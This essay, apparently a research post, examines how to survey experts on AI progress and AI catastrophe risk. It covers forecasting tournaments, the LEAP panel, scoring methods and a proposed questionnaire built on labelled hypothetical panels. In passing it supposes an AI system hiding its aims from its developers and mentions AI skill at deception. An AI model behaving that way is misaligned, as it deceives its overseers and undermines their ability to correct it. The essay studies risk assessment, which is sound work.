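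Seed questions take effort to write, so organisers usually pick experts by reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this practice in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011). They asked experts to predict their own and their peers' performance on sets of questions, then scored the answers. The experts largely agreed on who would do best, but their rankings poorly predicted actual performance. Researchers who rely on self-ratings, as Kriegler and colleagues did to pick core experts on climate tipping points, therefore have reason to check those ratings.

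Being an academic seems to improve forecasts more than being a specialist does. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (2026), Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues asked 127 economics professors and a representative sample of German adults to predict the results of a survey on school spending. Among survey respondents given no information about current spending, 77% wanted an increase. The professors predicted 65% on average, and the public predicted 47%. Specialising in the economics of education made little difference to the professors' accuracy.

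That may be because the task was to predict what Germans tell pollsters, which isn't what education economists study. But Vivalt and DellaVigna (2026), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found the same pattern across 66 research projects with known results. Academics predicted better than non-academics, but expertise in the field did not increase accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also notes that specialists are often poor forecasters in their own area, and that superforecasters' skill may not carry over from one subject to another.

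In a study by Grewenig and colleagues, members of the public who reported making more effort predicted more accurately, but those who said they had searched online or knew of related studies were not consistently more accurate. The researchers told one group that 78% had favoured higher spending in a similar survey in 2019. That was almost exactly the right answer, yet the group's average prediction was only 53%, so its members evidently gave the figure too little weight.

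Confidence can be a useful sign of expertise in some settings. According to Gruning and Krueger, it goes with accuracy when people get quick, accurate and inexpensive feedback on their judgments. Specialists on human extinction get no such feedback, so their confidence is a much weaker sign of expertise.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons made forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Four of the 38 concerned the performance of AI systems, and both the superforecasters and the specialists had given low probabilities to the actual results.

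| AI outcome | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists were less surprised than the superforecasters by AI progress, but their forecasts about green technology were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also expected almost twice as much carbon capture from the air as the superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were at least 30 times too high. Specialists may tend to expect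 rapid change in their own field, which would have made their AI forecasts more accurate whether or not they understood AI better.

Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

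The organisers also hoped to learn whose view of human extinction to trust. They found no significant correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. Short-run accuracy may call for skills that don't help with forecasting extinction, or the evidence on extinction may be so ambiguous that equally skilled people can reach very different views. The sample may also have been too small to show a link, because 38 questions measure individual skill imprecisely and the participants were all fairly good forecasters.

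### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the panel also writes out reasons for its forecasts, so someone like Lena would find it harder to type 50 and move on.

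Forecasts differed little between the kinds of expert. The public expected slower AI progress, and Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless or confused answers explained that. They grouped members of the public by their accuracy in other studies and found that the accurate ones expected neither more nor less progress than the rest. In this case, people's track records gave no reason to dismiss the public's view as guesswork.

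In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the best score that AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A comment below the post points out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. Three problems is a small number to judge anyone's competence on, but the median expert also did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030.

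The panel has since raised its expectations. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's ratings of AI's expected impact by 2040, given in summer 2025 and spring 2026 on a ten-level scale of how much technologies change society. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than the experts had in the earlier tournament, raised their ratings more.

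Individual answers changed much more than these averages did. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. It is hard to see what news from that period should have made one person in nine expect much less of AI. Some of those answers were probably unstable, like those Converse found among ordinary voters.

In the same survey, experts predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured 3.1 hours.

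These errors are all in the same direction, but they don't count as separate failures, because someone who expected AI to improve slowly in 2022 would have been wrong on every related question for the same reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt with the same pattern, in which AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. A 2025 survey by the website AI Digest is a counterexample. Its combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how prominent an issue AI would be for the public, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

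### Forecasting a Millennium Prize

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million reward from the Clay Mathematics Institute. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey from August and September 2025 in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. The median estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

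AI solved two of the problems about a year later. Some 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). OpenAI announced the solution on 8 September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians verified it by computer the next day. A week earlier, forecasters were still predicting that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in 2035, according to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

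The proofs will not make the experts' 10% forecast for 2027 wrong, because of the rules for counting a problem as solved. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. No proof from 2026 can therefore qualify before 2028. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster, had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

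An expert who gave 2% for 2027 because they thought AI incapable of creative mathematics will get the same excellent Brier score as Mayland. An expert who foresaw the proofs but gave 90% because they overlooked the two-year rule will get a terrible score. Brier scores measure how well each expert judged the question as written, which required knowledge of both AI and the prize rules.

The experts' written reasons are more informative. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that the current kind of AI lacked the necessary creativity, or that the rules made the early dates almost impossible. Only the creativity argument has turned out to be wrong. The wide spread of forecasts for 2030 also reflected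 both doubt about AI and different readings of "substantially assist". Asking separately when a correct proof would exist and when the institute would accept it would have shown how much of the disagreement was about AI.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Another LEAP question combined two kinds of uncertainty in one number. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panel members would then choose each description as the best match. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' report said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

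Bouchard objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one panel member is certain that progress will fall on the border between "moderate" and "rapid", so that half the panel will choose each. Another thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 50% chance that no one will. Both could write 50% for "rapid", though the first has no doubt about what will happen. The second could also reasonably write 0% or 100%, since those are the only results they think possible.

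Connacher Murphy defended the question as a way to use the panel's later judgment when no outside fact can settle the answer, and thought the results could be read as the probability that a scenario would match best. The share equals that probability if the whole panel will agree in 2030 and respondents give the average share they expect. Neither condition can be safely assumed here. Murphy noted that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, so panel members may disagree in 2030 even about what AI can do then. By 2 December 2025 the institute had reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

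### Uncertainty within and between forecasters

A survey that asks each person for a range of outcomes can show how much of the total spread comes from disagreement. Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another expects 4%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each economist's own variance (the standard deviation squared) is 1, and the variance of their central forecasts around the 3% average is also 1. The total variance is 2, half from the economists' own uncertainty and half from disagreement. If both expected 3% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the total would still be about 2, but all of it would come from their own uncertainty.

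Across all the LEAP questions that allowed forecasters to express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) extended the method with a survey that took eight hours on average. They asked for forecasts overall and under rapid AI progress, then worked out what each person's answers implied for slow or moderate progress. This let them separate uncertainty about which scenario will happen from uncertainty about what would follow in each one.

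| Source of the variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
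| Disagreement about which scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what advanced AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI will advance. They acknowledge that people may have imagined different abilities under the same scenario, which their calculation would count as disagreement about the economy. The calculation also merges slow and moderate progress, although the middle half of the economists' probabilities for slow progress ran from about 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for those two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. Separating the scenarios would move roughly one or two per cent of the variance, so the conclusion probably holds.

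These shares don't measure ambiguity. The researchers fitted one probability curve to each person's answers, and a wide curve could come from either Tomas or Lena. Even an economist with excellent evidence would give a fairly wide curve for growth, because economies are hard to predict.

Disagreement about the labour force accounted for about 12% of the variance for 2030 and 40% for 2050. Largely the same economists answered both questions, so their general competence was much the same, and the increase suggests that the evidence about 2050 is less clear. It could also mean that forecasting 2050 requires knowledge that only some of them have.

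Karger and colleagues also checked whether each person's answers were consistent. Probabilities for the three scenarios had to add up to 100%, and forecasts for the scenarios had to be compatible with the overall forecast. They contacted people whose answers failed these checks and let them revise, but the revisions made little difference to the combined results.

Some sets of forecasts had a subtler inconsistency in their variances. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 50% chance, with a variance of 4 for growth in that scenario, but gives a variance of only 1 for growth overall. Rapid progress alone contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the overall variance, so the other scenarios would need a negative variance, which is impossible. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' sets of forecasts failed this check, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the calculation. Superforecasters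 tended to fail less often than the economists, and the public more often. Some failures may come from the fitted curves, and passing shows that a forecaster was careful with probabilities but doesn't show that they know economics.

### Questions that nobody can score in time

Karger and colleagues' forecasts for 2030 can be scored in a few years, but forecasts of human extinction can't be scored usefully. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. If it hasn't happened by 2100, an expert who said 1% will have a Brier score of 0.0001 and one who said 5% will have 0.0025. Survival would hardly favour either expert, because one gave it a 99% chance and the other 95%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and good near-term proxies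 are hard to find.

Scoring also has trouble with ambiguity on questions that have answers. Ordinary scoring rules don't reward experts for honestly reporting a range, so an expert with a wide range may have to submit a single number or curve instead.

### Predicting other people's answers

One substitute is to score respondents against each other. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed asking people to give their own answer and predict what percentage of others will give each answer. Respondents score higher when their own answer is more common than the group predicted, and when their predictions are accurate.

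If respondents expect 15% of the sample to choose "outside my field" and 35% do, each person who chose it scores ln(0.35/0.15), or 0.85. The other 65% gave a probability, which respondents expected 85% to do, so each of them scores ln(0.65/0.85), or −0.27. Admitting ignorance scores higher here because respondents underestimated how many others lacked a view.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than others do, so a person's true answer is the one most likely to be more common than the average prediction. Prelec proved that if everyone else answers honestly, each person does best by being honest too. The proof assumes a large sample whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. AI researchers, economists and policy staff may not fit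 that description.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method on over 2,000 psychologists in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). They asked the psychologists about practices such as falsifying data, and told some of them that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The psychologists may have responded to the request for honesty more than to the scoring, but the result suggests that specialists can be persuaded to admit to fraud, which is more embarrassing than a lack of competence.

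People's predictions of others' answers can also help identify knowledge. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most others to say yes. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, even if only a minority gives that answer. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) tested this method on 490 questions. Choosing the answer that was more popular than predicted led to about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

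The same rule could mislead on AI risk. Suppose 20% of AI researchers think catastrophe is likely, and their colleagues, who rarely meet them, expect the figure to be only 10%. "Likely" is then more popular than predicted, so the rule would favor it even if the 20% belonged to a close-knit community that shared a mistake. In the Pennsylvania case, the minority knew a fact that anyone could look up, but when the evidence is ambiguous, a larger-than-expected minority may only have a different opinion.

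In reciprocal scoring, two groups forecast the same question, and members of each group earn rewards for coming close to the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to look for the truth can best match it by doing the same. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), and found that forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those whose rewards depended on the actual outcomes.

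That doesn't show that the method works on extinction, where both groups may know the same famous number. If Lena remembers reading that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, she can write 5% and match the other group's median almost exactly. Ruth, who believes 50%, would also earn more by writing 5%. Tomas, who has a wide range, would have to name one number, and several people with equally wide ranges could settle on 5% without thinking the evidence supports it. The agreement between the groups would then make the evidence look clear.

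The Forecasting Research Institute could test whether predicting other people's answers measures competence, because it already has the same people's forecasts on many questions. It could ask LEAP's members to predict the panel's median on each new question, then wait for the questions that resolve within a year or two. If the members who predict the panel best also forecast events best, that would give some support for using the method on long-run questions. If they only know what other experts think, they should forecast events no better than someone who copies the median.

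## A questionnaire that keeps ambiguity and competence apart

A respondent who copies the panel's median can pass for an expert, and a specialist who gives a wide range can look uninformed. Every method tried so far misjudges some respondents, but the methods misjudge different people, so a questionnaire that combines several should do better than any one alone.

### One question in six steps

Suppose researchers want to know how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe before 2050, and use the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of a tenth of the world's population killed within five years. They could ask in six steps.

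1. Respondents read the definition and decide whether three cases fit it. An AI-designed virus that kills a billion people in two years counts. A cyberattack that kills two million doesn't, and neither does a world where people hand every important decision to machines but nobody dies. Anyone who gets a case wrong sees the definition again.
2. Everyone takes a five-minute knowledge test. They mark which of 12 technical terms they know, four of them invented, and give ranges for six quantities that the researchers can check within weeks.
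3. Respondents choose whether to go on. Those who don't can tick "outside my competence" or "the question is unclear", and explain why.
4. Those who go on give the lowest and highest probabilities they think the current evidence allows, then the single number they would choose if they had to.
5. They name a finding that could appear within three years and would change their range. They estimate how likely it is, and give the range they would hold with it and without it.
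6. The researchers publish the results for each group separately.

The three cases reveal misreadings that a probability would hide. In the 2026 MIT study of AI risks, Noetel counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or something less tangible, such as a global loss of privacy. An expert who gave such an outcome a 20% probability could have had any of these in mind. Noetel's team did test a draft on six experts, who explained their reasoning as they filled it in. The experts objected that the original financial threshold of $10 billion was too low, so the team raised it.

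In the knowledge test, the invented terms catch people who overclaim, and the six quantities work like Cooke's seed questions. One quantity might be the best score that any AI system will have achieved on a named programming test by the end of next month. Questions about the near future are useful because respondents fill in the form on a computer and can easily consult a chatbot, which can define a real term and may expose an invented one but can't look up next month's score. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment with obscure questions about films. People who could consult a language model were less willing to say "I don't know", even when its advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

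Six quantities are too few to rank experts but enough to sort them roughly. For each, respondents give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. Someone whose ranges really contain the answer 90% of the time has about an 89% chance of giving ranges that contain at least five of the six answers. Someone whose ranges contain it only half the time has an 11% chance. The researchers would need to set a maximum width, or people could pass by giving very wide ranges. The questions should not all concern AI's abilities, because one surprising advance could then make good judges miss several at once.

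The separate boxes follow the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which has offered them since 2009 (*The Survey questions*). When the free will question was repeated in 2020, 5.1% of respondents were agnostic or undecided, 1.7% found the question too unclear, and 1.4% were not familiar enough with the issue.

The AI questionnaire doesn't need such a box for people who think the evidence is too thin for a number, because they can give a range of 0 to 100%, as Tomas would. A single confidence scale would work badly for him if, as pstblog suggests, people find it odd to call themselves "confidently uncertain".

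The order of the steps could affect who declines. A hard test might make modest specialists feel ignorant and leave. To find out, the researchers could ask a random half of the sample to decide before the test whether to continue.

The answers about future evidence let researchers check each range for consistency. Suppose an expert gives a range of 2% to 40% and names one possible finding, that an advanced AI system has hidden its aims from its developers in ordinary use. The expert gives this a 25% chance, and would move to 5–70% if it happened and 1–30% if it didn't. These answers are consistent because 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2% and 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. The specialists who judge whether the finding is relevant should not see the range, so they can't mark experts down for being too worried or too calm.

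### Two panels with the same median

Two hypothetical panels have 100 members each. In Panel A, 80 members are informed about the subject. They think the evidence allows any probability from 2% to 40%, and say 10% if forced to pick one number. The other 20 are outsiders who write 50%. Panel B has 20 informed members, who accept the same range and also say 10%. Of its 80 outsiders, 30 write 1%, 20 write 10% and 30 write 50%.

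| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the single numbers | 10% | 10% |
| Mean of the single numbers | 18% | 19.3% |
| Middle half of the single numbers | All 10% | 1% to 50% |
| People who give a range | 80 | 20 |
| Their range | 2% to 40% | 2% to 40% |
| "Outside my competence" | 20 | 80 |

An ordinary survey would produce only the top three rows, which mislead about both panels. The people in Panel A who know the evidence would accept anything from 2% to 40%, but the evidence seems to support a precise figure because most of the panel gives exactly 10%. Panel B's specialists agree with each other, and everyone who wrote 1% or 50% is an outsider, but these rows make the panel look like a profession split between optimists and pessimists.

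Outsiders can also shift Panel B's median easily. If a frightening news story moved 20 of them from 10% to 50%, the median would jump to 30% without any specialist changing their mind. Panel A's median would stay at 10% whatever its outsiders answered.

The bottom three rows would help an official more. Every informed member of either panel would find a precaution sensible if it is worth its cost at a 1% risk, and none would if it is worth its cost only above 50%. For a precaution that is worth its cost at 10%, the official has to decide how to act when the evidence is ambiguous, or pay for research that might narrow the range. Recruiting more specialists would show whether Panel B's 20 are typical, but Panel A already has plenty of specialists.

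Analysts can still lose this information by merging answers. If the informed members of both panels voted "uncertain" and the outsiders voted "no opinion", a category that combines the two, like the one the Economics Observatory used, would make it look as if nobody in either panel had an opinion.

The table assumes that every outsider admits to being one. If none does, the researchers have to rely on the test of six quantities, which 89% of informed people and 11% of outsiders pass. In Panel A, about 71 informed people and two outsiders would pass, so 97% of those who pass would know the subject. In Panel B, about 18 informed people and nine outsiders would pass, so a third of those who pass would be outsiders. If half of Panel B's outsiders ticked "outside my competence", only about four of the 22 who passed would be outsiders. The test therefore works worst on panels with few specialists,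 where the researchers need it most, and the opt-out partly corrects this.

### Evidence for and evidence against

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a smaller change to current practice. Policymakers would still ask for the probability of a catastrophe, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

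He explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance, and would disappear if you saw the other three sides.

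These two questions would improve the six-step questionnaire, because a range doesn't show whether the evidence is missing or conflicting. Ruth would report strong evidence on both sides, and Tomas would report weak evidence on both. The questionnaire would still need the competence test, because Lena could truthfully answer that she knows of no evidence either way, which is almost what Tomas would say.

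Lohn's calculations also show why researchers should ask for each of these figures rather than derive one from another. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives a combined Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the same rule gives about 4% for both Belief and Plausibility.

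The informed members of Panels A and B raise a similar problem. If their range means 2% certainty that a catastrophe will happen and 60% certainty that it won't, the other 38% is ignorance. Lohn's formula for a single probability then gives 0.02/(0.02 + 0.60), or about 3%, but they said 10%. The formula ignores the 38%, in effect assuming that it would divide in the same proportion as the rest, and an expert may have good reason to expect a different split.

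Combining experts' judgments is riskier still when they have read the same papers, because Dempster's rule treats each person as a source of new evidence. If researchers applied it to just two of the panels' informed members, the upper figure would fall from 40% to 16%, and with 20 members it would fall almost to zero. The panel would seem nearly sure that no catastrophe was coming, although every informed member thought the chance might be as high as 40%. For people who have judged the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average.

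He acknowledges that the strength of evidence is as hard to quantify as a probability, and that analysts have had less practice with it. He also admits that the methods of combining answers can give strange results. His main claim is that the extra questions would help people describe and discuss risks, and using them for that purpose takes very little effort. An official who puts them to an adviser can also ask follow-up questions, which survey respondents don't get.

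### The MIT study of 24 risks

The Noetel study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025. It invited 826 people, whom it found in its own database or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other experts, up to 109 of the 272, came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves.

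To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. All but three met the job requirement. The team did not test anyone's knowledge.

Experts chose which of the 24 risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those. The number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The average expert claimed competence in only about eight risks, despite having just qualified as an expert on AI risk. But they judged their own competence, so their choices depended on how competent they felt.

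Noetel describes a "don't know" option for questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not for the severity ratings. Noetel also doesn't mention asking experts to rate their confidence. To rate severity, experts divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over five years. This records more than a single number would, but it doesn't separate ambiguity from ordinary risk.

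Someone who had no idea and divided the points evenly across the five severity levels would give catastrophe 20%. If a third of the people rating a risk did that and the rest gave catastrophe 5%, the average would be 10%. The study's main finding is that 18 of the 24 risks reached that level, with at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments take no extra precautions. The average severity of the five worst risks was 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, whereas an even split gives exactly 3, so the experts did not all split their points evenly, but the averages don't show how many did.

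The study's error margins don't measure ambiguity either. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. Recruiting more experts would narrow it, even if every one of them thought the evidence was consistent with any chance from 2% to 60%.

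Noetel says the figures summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that 10% is only a reference level for comparing risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for a wider audience, states in a headline that 18 of 24 risk areas "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", though the sentence below attributes this to the experts.

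The experts' written reasons are probably the study's best feature. The severity scale had no suitable category for the risk that AI systems themselves might suffer, so experts had instructions to adapt the one for human rights. Several explained that their ratings reflected doubts about how to do this, and the team left the results out of its charts. Without the comments, it would have looked as if the experts who gave low ratings thought the risk was unimportant. An "unclear" box would have revealed the problem sooner.

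Noetel also separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. More evidence could settle who is exposed to a risk, but whether a company that supplies computing power should be responsible for what its customers do is partly a moral question. Neither a knowledge test nor new data would make people agree on that, so a questionnaire should ask such questions separately from those about probabilities.

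Feedback between rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also hide a lack of competence. In Panel B, the 60 outsiders who wrote 1% or 50% would see that 10% was the most common answer, and many might switch to it. The panel would then appear to have reached agreement through discussion. The MIT team showed experts charts of everyone's answers along with the reasons. It also pre-filled each person's previous answers, so an unchanged answer could mean conviction or just that the person had skipped the question. Researchers who use several rounds should therefore publish the first-round answers too, and could show people the reasons before the numbers.

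### Who leaves and who writes the test

A box marked "outside my competence" may remove more people from one side of the debate than from the other. Noetel suspects that experts who nominate themselves are more worried about AI than most, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. If 40 researchers in a sample of 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other 60 put it at 1%, the median is 1%. If 40 of the sceptics then opt out because they have never studied the subject, along with five of the worried, the median rises to 20%.

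The researchers can reduce this problem by asking people who opt out for a rough guess on the last page, and publishing those guesses separately. If the guesses resemble everyone else's, the opt-out box hasn't favoured a side. If they are much lower, readers will know that many sceptics opted out, and can decide how much weight to give the views of people who say they can't judge the question. The form should also state that a range such as 0 to 0.1% is a complete answer, so that people who have reasons for dismissing the risk don't have to claim ignorance to express their view.

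Whoever writes the knowledge test has even more influence over the result. Field found that 70% of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, so most of them would fail a test that required this term. His respondents fell into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group knew less about safety research, so such a test would mainly remove people who are less worried. On a test about Markov random fields, 44% of the academics would fail, and safety researchers would tend to do worse because they knew less about advanced machine learning than others did.

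Suppose 32 of the 40 worried researchers and 18 of the 60 sceptics in the sample of 100 pass a test on AI safety. The median among those who pass is 20%. If 20 of the worried and 48 of the sceptics pass a test on machine learning, the median among those who pass is 1%. A researcher could therefore determine which median is reported by choosing the test.

This is a good reason not to exclude people based on a test. Researchers can give everyone both tests, keep every answer, and report the results by group.

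| Tests passed | Researchers | Share who say 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 31 | 52% |
| AI safety only | 19 | 84% |
| Machine learning only | 37 | 11% |
| Neither | 13 | 31% |
| Whole sample | 100 | 40% |

These invented figures match the pass rates above. If they were real, opinion would depend heavily on which kind of knowledge people have, and people with both kinds would be evenly divided. A critic of either test could ignore it and use the remaining results. If nearly everyone who passed both tests had agreed, that would have been stronger evidence than agreement within one specialism, because the two groups of specialists probably have different biases.

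As a further safeguard, each camp could write half of the test and veto questions it considers irrelevant to the risk. The researchers could also publish the questions and the anonymous answers so that anyone can try a different pass mark. The six quantities are harder to slant than vocabulary because they have factual answers, but the choice of quantities can still favour one side. For example, during a period of fast progress, questions about AI systems' test scores will reward people who always expect fast progress.

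None of this proves that the test measures the ability to judge the chance of a catastrophe, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check it against. The groups in the table differ in what they know, but it is debatable whether that knowledge improves their forecasts, which is one more reason to report all the groups.

### Hedging and length

A cautious academic may avoid commitment by giving a range of 1% to 80%. No one can blame them for it, but an official learns almost nothing from it. The questionnaire limits this by also asking for a single number and asking what finding would change the range. The six quantities help too, because someone who gave narrow, accurate ranges for them does not hedge habitually.

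A single number for 2050 commits an expert to little, but estimating the six quantities is more likely to embarrass them because the answers will be known within weeks.

The questionnaire's length is a more practical problem. In the MIT study, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. If the knowledge test takes five minutes and the other steps take seven minutes per risk, a survey of ten risks would take 75 minutes, compared with about 16 for the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

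PhilPapers dealt with a similar problem by giving every philosopher 40 main questions and ten of 60 more specialised ones, with the option to answer the rest (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). About half completed all 100. A survey on AI risk could give everyone the knowledge test and two risks chosen at random, which would take 19 minutes. With 2,400 respondents and ten risks, 480 people would answer questions on each risk. If only a fifth of them knew the subject, each risk would still get 96 informed answers.

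Even when the work is divided, respondents may be tempted to tick "outside my competence" to save time, because the box ends the question early. The researchers could remove this advantage by giving everyone who opts out another question of the same length, perhaps about their own specialism. Lena would then spend seven minutes on image compression, a subject on which she can give useful answers.

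Some people will still give up partway. The researchers should record where each person stops and compare the test scores of those who leave with those who stay. Results for the smaller groups are also less precise. If half of the 96 informed people favour some view, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, compared with two for all 2,400. But the estimate from the larger sample describes a mixture of people who can judge the question and people who can't.
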